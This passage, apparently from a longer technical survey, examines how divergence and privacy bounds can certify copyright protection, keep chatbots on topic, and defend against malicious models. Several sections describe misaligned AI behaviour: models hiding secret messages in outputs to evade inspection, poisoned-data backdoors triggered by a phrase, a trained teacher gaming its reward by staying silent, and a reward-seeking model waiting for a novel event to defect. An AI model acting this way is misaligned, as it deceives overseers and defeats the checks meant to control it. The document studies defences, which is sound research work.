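A legislature could go further and create a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability. For example, it might protect a developer from claims over outputs if training met a fixed ε. The rule would have to specify the unit that ε covers. VaultGemma's ε covers only a short sequence, so a safe harbour that accepted it would also block the claims of novelists, whose books fill many sequences. The rule would also have to count copies of a work and works derived from it. Otherwise the owners of the most quoted works would lose their claims even though the guarantee protects those works least.

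Elkin-Koren and colleagues prefer not to turn copyright's flexible standards into a pass-or-fail test. They suggest that computer scientists help courts by measuring how original each element of a work is compared with a large body of earlier work. A plot device found in thousands of earlier novels would get a low score, and a court could give a later writer more freedom to use it. That would help with step 3 of the argument, where a dependence limit is least informative. But courts would need to interpret low scores carefully, because a famous character may be common in the data only through unauthorised copies.

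Cohen proposes an indemnification rule for who pays when copying occurs. The model's provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, and otherwise the user would. Experts for each side could examine the data and testify, and nobody would have to reconstruct what the user was thinking.

The proposal responds to the harshness of present law, under which a person can infringe copyright without meaning to or knowing it. Lee and colleagues think the precedent on unconscious copying fits generative models well, so that someone who asks her own model for an ice princess and gets Elsa would be in the same position as George Harrison, who was held liable for unconsciously copying a song. Cohen thinks strict liability may be unjust here, because a user can't reliably tell whether an output copies something she has never seen. Penalties therefore can't make her more careful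 to avoid such copying.

Many AI companies already promise to cover their users' copyright liability, with exceptions. When Cohen checked OpenAI's terms in June 2025, they excluded cases where the user had modified the output or combined it with another company's products. Cohen considers such exceptions sensible but hard to apply, since someone may have to work out how a picture was made and which tools changed it. Under his rule, the user could edit the output without losing protection. The provider could reduce its risk of liability by cleaning its data, or require a data supplier to cover the loss.

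The rule works as intended only if training is differentially private. Otherwise, a model might memorize a work that appears just once, and a blameless user would have to pay. Under differential privacy, a user who copies a work that appears once has either caused the copying herself or been very unlucky. The provider would nearly always pay for the copying of a famous novel, because such a novel appears many times in any large collection. The rule doesn't change the owner's rights or require a finding that the model transformed anything, because it only divides the cost between the user and the provider.

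## Certifying other behaviour with the same kinds of bound

Vyas and colleagues state the event bound behind near access-freeness for any event, meaning any set of outputs, so it is not specific to copying. If a model is within *k* bits of a reference model on a prompt, it produces an output from the set at most 2^*k* times as often as the reference does. The set could contain every text that explains how to evade tax, or every program with a hidden security flaw.

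The limit is useful only if the reference almost never produces such an output, and ordinary chatbots can do so more often than a simple test suggests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test with 313 harmful requests and no attempt to trick the models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable token, an automated judge found harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. If the reference has a one in 10,000 chance of answering a request harmfully, a limit above about 13 bits rules nothing out.

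A developer can measure such a risk for a particular prompt with the method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), which computes statistical limits on the chance of a harmful answer. The method searches the continuations most likely to turn harmful, so it can give a useful lower limit even when the chance is extremely small. But a limit for one prompt does not apply to another, and an attacker can choose the prompt.

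### Keeping a chatbot to its subject

One way around this problem is to use a reference that never sees the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. Their method, VALID, works as follows:

1. Train a small "guide" model *G* only on the permitted subject.
2. Let a large general model *L* draft an answer *y* to the prompt *x*. Call its length in tokens *N*.
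3. Compare *L*(*y*|*x*) with *G*(*y*), the guide's probability for the answer without any prompt. If the answer is more than *k* bits per token likelier under *L*, discard it.
4. Try up to *T* times, then decline to answer.

Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt *x* and every answer *y*, the resulting system *M* satisfies

*M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)*

The bound holds because, on each try, the system returns *y* only if *L* drafts it and the test accepts it. The test accepts *y* only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), so the chance of returning *y* on that try is also at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). Over *T* tries, the chance is at most *T* times that bound. A prompt cannot change *G*, so if it makes a forbidden answer very probable under *L*, the test rejects that answer.

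Whether the limit is useful depends on how *k* compares with the guide's surprisal per token. Suppose the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, or 6.6 bits of surprisal. The table shows the limit on that answer with one try.

| Threshold *k*, bits per token | 20-token answer | 40-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^−28 | 10^−56 |
| 5 | 10^−10 | 10^−20 |
| 7 | none (the formula gives 139) | none (the formula gives 19,000) |

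If the threshold is below 6.6 bits, the limit gets stronger as the answer gets longer, but above that it is vacuous at every length. A low threshold will also discard some good medical answers, because the large model is more confident than the guide about those too.

Emde and colleagues measured this loss of performance with Llama 3 8B as the large model and a 184-million-parameter guide trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. Llama alone scored 73.4 per cent on a medical benchmark. They then counted an item only if Llama answered correctly and the test also accepted the correct written answer. The score fell to 66.7 per cent with a limit of 10^−5 on each off-topic text in their sample, and to 47.7 per cent with a limit of 10^−10.

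They suggest a limit of about 10^−9 for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. The score at that limit must lie between 47.7 and 66.7 per cent, and is probably nearer 47.7.

Even a limit of 10^−9 may not achieve the goal, because it applies to each forbidden text separately. If there are a million ways to word the same tax advice, each with a limit of 10^−9, the limit on the chance of producing any of them is one in a thousand. At ten requests a second, the theorem would permit an average of one off-topic answer every 100 seconds. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the limits over all forbidden texts, so they report the worst case in a finite sample. Covering the whole set would require estimating the guide's total chance of producing any forbidden text.

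The drawback of ignoring the prompt is that the guide cannot be used to check whether an answer fits the question. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing tax reports but a bad one to a question about showering, and a guide that sees only the answer treats both cases the same. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide often cannot distinguish a sentence from its opposite. The method can therefore keep a medical chatbot on the topic of medicine, but it cannot ensure that the medical advice is right.

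### Agreement among several models

VALID requires a guide that the developer trusts. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) consider a developer who has several models and believes that some are safe, but does not know which. Inspecting the outputs may not help, because a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture so well that no efficient test can detect it. However, that model will usually give the picture a much higher probability than the other models do.

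Suppose there are *n* models and at least *s* of them are safe. Consensus sampling repeats two steps for up to *R* rounds:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output *y* from it.
2. Ask every model for its probability of *y*. Return *y* with probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest figures divided by the average of all *n*.

If no round returns an output, the system abstains. For every prompt and every set *U* of unsafe outputs,

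*P(output is in U) ≤ R × average chance of U under the s safest models*

This is because multiplying the chance of drawing *y* by the chance of accepting it cancels the average over all *n* models and leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. That cannot exceed the average over the safe models, whatever probabilities the other models assign. Over *R* rounds, the total chance of outputting *y* is therefore at most *R* times the safe models' average. In terms of near access-freeness, the system stays within log₂ *R* bits of a mixture of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues note that CP-Δ corresponds to the case where *s* is 1.

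Suppose two of three models each produce something unsafe once in a billion answers, while the third is malicious and always does. Picking a model at random would give an unsafe answer a third of the time. Consensus sampling with 20 rounds would give one at most once in 50 million answers. But if a jailbreak prompt makes the two safer models misbehave one time in ten, the upper limit on the probability of an unsafe answer is 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors, where an attacker would have to plant the same hidden behaviour in several models, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once.

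The main drawback is abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on how often it happens when most of the models are safe and the safe models' output distributions overlap. With three models, two of them safe, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most (1 − overlap/2)^*R*. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. The table shows how many rounds this formula requires to keep abstention below 1 per cent, and the resulting limit on unsafe answers if each safe model gives them at a rate of one in a billion.

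| Overlap of the safe models | Rounds needed | Limit on unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44 | 1 in 23 million |
| 0.001 | 9,200 | 1 in 109,000 |
| One in a million | 9.2 million | 1 in 109 |
| One in a billion | 9.2 billion | none |

The last two rows may be closer to what happens with long texts. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with output length. They expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula.

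Their picture experiment avoided this difficulty. It used 30 prompts and three sources: two independent copies of the same image generator and a third source that hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 test pictures that contained one, but consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round and on none with four rounds. The two safe sources had the same distribution, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it easy to detect. The results match the proof's predictions, but they do not show how often separately developed models would agree.

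The malicious models can still leak information by choosing among the safe models' drafts. Kalai and colleagues show that, for *R* rounds, this leaks at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits per response. With 15 rounds the limit is 4 bits, so reliably leaking a 67-bit card number would take at least 17 responses. As with choosing among 64 drafts, the leak accumulates over a conversation.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. If every round fails, it returns one of the rejected drafts as a fallback. This adds a term to the limit on unsafe answers, equal to the chance that all *R* rounds fail times the chance that the fallback is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible for large *R*. But if each round has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and there are 20 rounds, 99.8 per cent of answers come from the fallback, and the limit is little better than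 the chance that the fallback is unsafe.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on language models they had fine-tuned on separate datasets. Each dataset taught a useful habit of ending answers with a joke and an unwanted habit of starting them with a particular word, which differed between datasets. Under the strictest setting, which assumes that only one model is safe, consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests.

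Their alternative combines the models token by token, uses the combination to write new training answers, and trains a fresh model on them. The new model kept the joke in 94 per cent of answers and used the unwanted words in none of 320 answers. Their evidence for the method is experimental, and the method depends on the sources having different faults. In a medical test with four models, they let any three of the four decide. Bad advice appeared in 1 of 80 answers when one model had learned from bad advice, and in 36 of 80 when three had.

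### Estimating the limit from past outputs

A developer who can tolerate some failures can choose the limit by measurement. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe model, a record of its past outputs and which of them broke a rule, and an untested new model. It caps the new model's probability for each output at β times the safe model's, then rescales the probabilities.

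To choose β, they reweight past outputs by how likely each would be under the capped model. They start with a small β and raise it until the estimated violation rate, plus an allowance for the next, unseen output, would exceed the rate the user accepts. They prove that the resulting model's expected violation rate is at most the accepted rate plus a term for how much β could change if one past observation were different. In practice they estimate the weights, because calculating them exactly takes too long.

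In a simulation of biological molecule design, more than 80 per cent of an uncontrolled model's proposals became unusable. The cap kept the share of unusable proposals under control, and a moderate cap slightly improved the designs, apparently because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The method suits failures that are common and do little harm. Its guarantee is an average over prompts, so the violation rate may be much higher on some of them. Very strict limits also require a very large record, because the allowance for the unseen output is at least 1/(*m* + 1) with *m* past outputs. A user who accepts one violation in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 past outputs, even if none of them broke the rule.

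### When the reference is only an imitation

Developers commonly limit divergence from a reference when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to increase a numerical reward. The reward never captures exactly what the developer wants, so a penalty on KL divergence keeps the model close to an earlier one that learned to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this protection can fail with a highly capable model. (The first author is Michael Cohen, not the Aloni Cohen who defined clean-room protection.)

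The earlier model only imitates the people the developer trusts. Suppose those people would never take a certain action, but the earlier model gives it a probability of 1 per cent because its training data did not rule the action out. The people's divergence from the earlier model is then only 0.015 bits, and a new model that copies the earlier model exactly has zero divergence from it. But the new model's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never would.

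More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One program might predict that people always behave normally, and another that they behave normally until some event that has never happened, then pursue only reward. Both fit all past data equally well. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. A reward-seeking model can therefore wait for such an event and switch to the second behaviour while diverging from the imitator by only about Δ bits.

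Cohen and colleagues prove that this quantity does not depend on how safe the imitated people are. The amount of training data affects it only because the new event must be absent from that data. But as the data grows, there continue to be simple events that have never happened, and the shortest description of one lengthens extraordinarily slowly.

They also ran a small experiment in which Mixtral, a language model, played a student and a model they trained played the teacher. They rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive, and limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (one nat is 1.44 bits). The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either and earned a safe, neutral score. The first few silences used most of the allowed divergence. Later silences added little, because Mixtral assigns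 a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. Another language model rated the teaching of Mixtral without this training above that of the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 consists of a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student. The event bound still held in this experiment, but the imitator was too likely to produce the bad behaviour for the bound to rule it out.

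KL divergence limits only an average, which is a weakness here too. If the reference behaves badly once in 22,000 conversations, a limit of 5 nats allows bad behaviour in up to 0.7 per cent of conversations under maximum divergence, but up to about 57 per cent under KL divergence. Adding more references does not fix this. Narang and colleagues show that minimising KL divergence from two models averages them. If one model has made a bad output 100 times as likely and the other has not changed, the result still makes that output at least 10 times as likely.

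Cohen and colleagues reply to their own objection with an argument based on an imitator introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are only two possible actions, A and B. One description gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator takes A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6, and asks a human for help the remaining 10 per cent of the time.

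If the true description is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. Any model within a given KL limit of this imitator is therefore also within that limit of the person. The method takes the smallest of several probabilities, as CP-Δ does, but omits CP-Δ's rescaling, which can turn a tiny shared probability into a large one.

The reply works in theory, but nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues think a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every important possibility. The other drawback is that a person must answer the imitator's requests for help, although these become rarer as it learns.

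### Poisoned training data

Formal limits on what a model takes from one training item can also limit the behaviour that item teaches. An attacker might publish web pages that teach a model a backdoor, which is a harmful response to a secret trigger phrase. Differential privacy with a small ε limits how much any one page can raise the probability of that response.

However, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs a few hundred documents, and that the number barely depends on the size of the model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, though they made up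 only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger gave a similar result. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language, but the rate varied with how the backdoor was planted.

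By group privacy, a guarantee with a given ε for one document allows 250 documents to change a probability by up to a factor of *e*^(250ε). The table shows the resulting bounds, with δ = 0, if a model trained without the poisoned documents would respond to the trigger in the same way once in a billion tries.

| ε for one document | Factor for one document | Factor for 250 documents | Limit on the backdoor response |
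|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 12 | 1 in 82 million |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 270,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 7.2 × 10^10 | none |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 10^109 | none |
| 2 | 7.4 | about 10^217 | none |

The guarantee would give a limit only if ε were below about 0.083. VaultGemma's ε is 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which would fill at least 411 such sequences, so the factor would be at least *e*^822, or about 10^357. The published guarantee therefore does not rule the attack out, though the attack might still fail on VaultGemma. Noor and colleagues found that private fine-tuning suppressed repeated phone numbers far better than its theorem guarantees, and the same could be true of backdoors.

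Partition defences instead give guarantees in terms of the number of poisoned items. The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every output. A poisoned item is in only one shard, so it can change at most one vote, which narrows the leading answer's margin over the runner-up by at most two. If the margin is at least 2*m* + 1 votes, no change to *m* training items can alter the result.

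Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied this to a model that chooses which software tool to use. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 shards. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the models choose a different valid tool, which is close to the most that 500 votes can guarantee. The system chose correctly in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent without fine-tuning. But running all 500 models on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3 seconds.

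The guarantee weakens quickly for longer text, because an early change affects everything after it. With human preference data split into 20 shards, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee only that about the first six tokens of a typical answer would stay the same if one example was poisoned. With nine poisoned examples, they could guarantee half a token or less on average. They therefore also calculate how many examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful phrase, which is usually a larger number.

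Measured protection again exceeded the guarantee. When 10 per cent of the preference data was poisoned, far more than the guarantee covers, voting cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 49 to 6 per cent.

These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in all of them. To guard against 250 poisoned pretraining documents, a developer would need at least 501 separately pretrained models that all agreed. Splitting the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' study, 260 billion tokens, among 501 models would give each about 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the study's smallest dataset.

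Most of the model behaviour developers care about comes from far more than 250 documents. A model's politeness, political slant or willingness to flatter users may reflect millions of pages, and removing any one page would change almost nothing. A limit on the effect of one item is therefore easy to satisfy and does not constrain the behaviour. For the same reason, such a limit does not prevent the flood of new romances.

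### Which constraints fit

An event bound is useful when each output either breaks a rule or does not, and someone can supply a reference that almost never breaks it. The table applies these two conditions to several kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour to prevent | Can one output show it? | Is there a reference that almost never does it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting a long protected text | Yes, once a court or developer decides what counts as similar | A model trained without the text |
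| Leaving the permitted subject | Usually | A small model trained only on that subject |
| Hiding a long secret message | Yes, for someone with the decoding key | Any model that is not trying to hide it |
| A backdoor from known documents | Yes | A model trained without all of them |
| Helping with dangerous requests | Usually | Doubtful for ordinary chatbots, judging by Llama 3.1 8B |
| Making false statements | Only together with the question and the facts | No |
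| Showing poor judgement | Often not | No |

The bound is useful only when the secret message in the third row is long enough that an honest model rarely matches it by chance. An honest model matches a one-bit message half the time, but matches a 67-bit message only about once in 10^20 outputs.

Honesty mainly fails the second condition. The event bound would hold for the set of false answers to a question even if nobody could list them. But suppose the most reliable model available gives a false answer 5 per cent of the time. A model within 2 bits of it could do so 20 per cent of the time, and a 5-bit limit would not constrain the rate at all. Even at zero bits, the bound only guarantees that the new model gives false answers no more often than the reference model. Voting among models does not solve this, because models that learned from the same sources may give the same false answers.

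Good judgement is harder still to certify. It often shows only over a series of decisions, and it includes acting when action is needed. A system that always declines to answer meets every limit on bad outputs, but declining is often a mistake. A developer could define "failing to do the right thing" as the forbidden event, but the reference would then have to do the right thing almost every time, and anyone who had such a reference could use it instead. Emde and colleagues' guide could be small and weak because it only had to not be trained on other subjects, but leaving material out of a model's training data does not give it good judgement.
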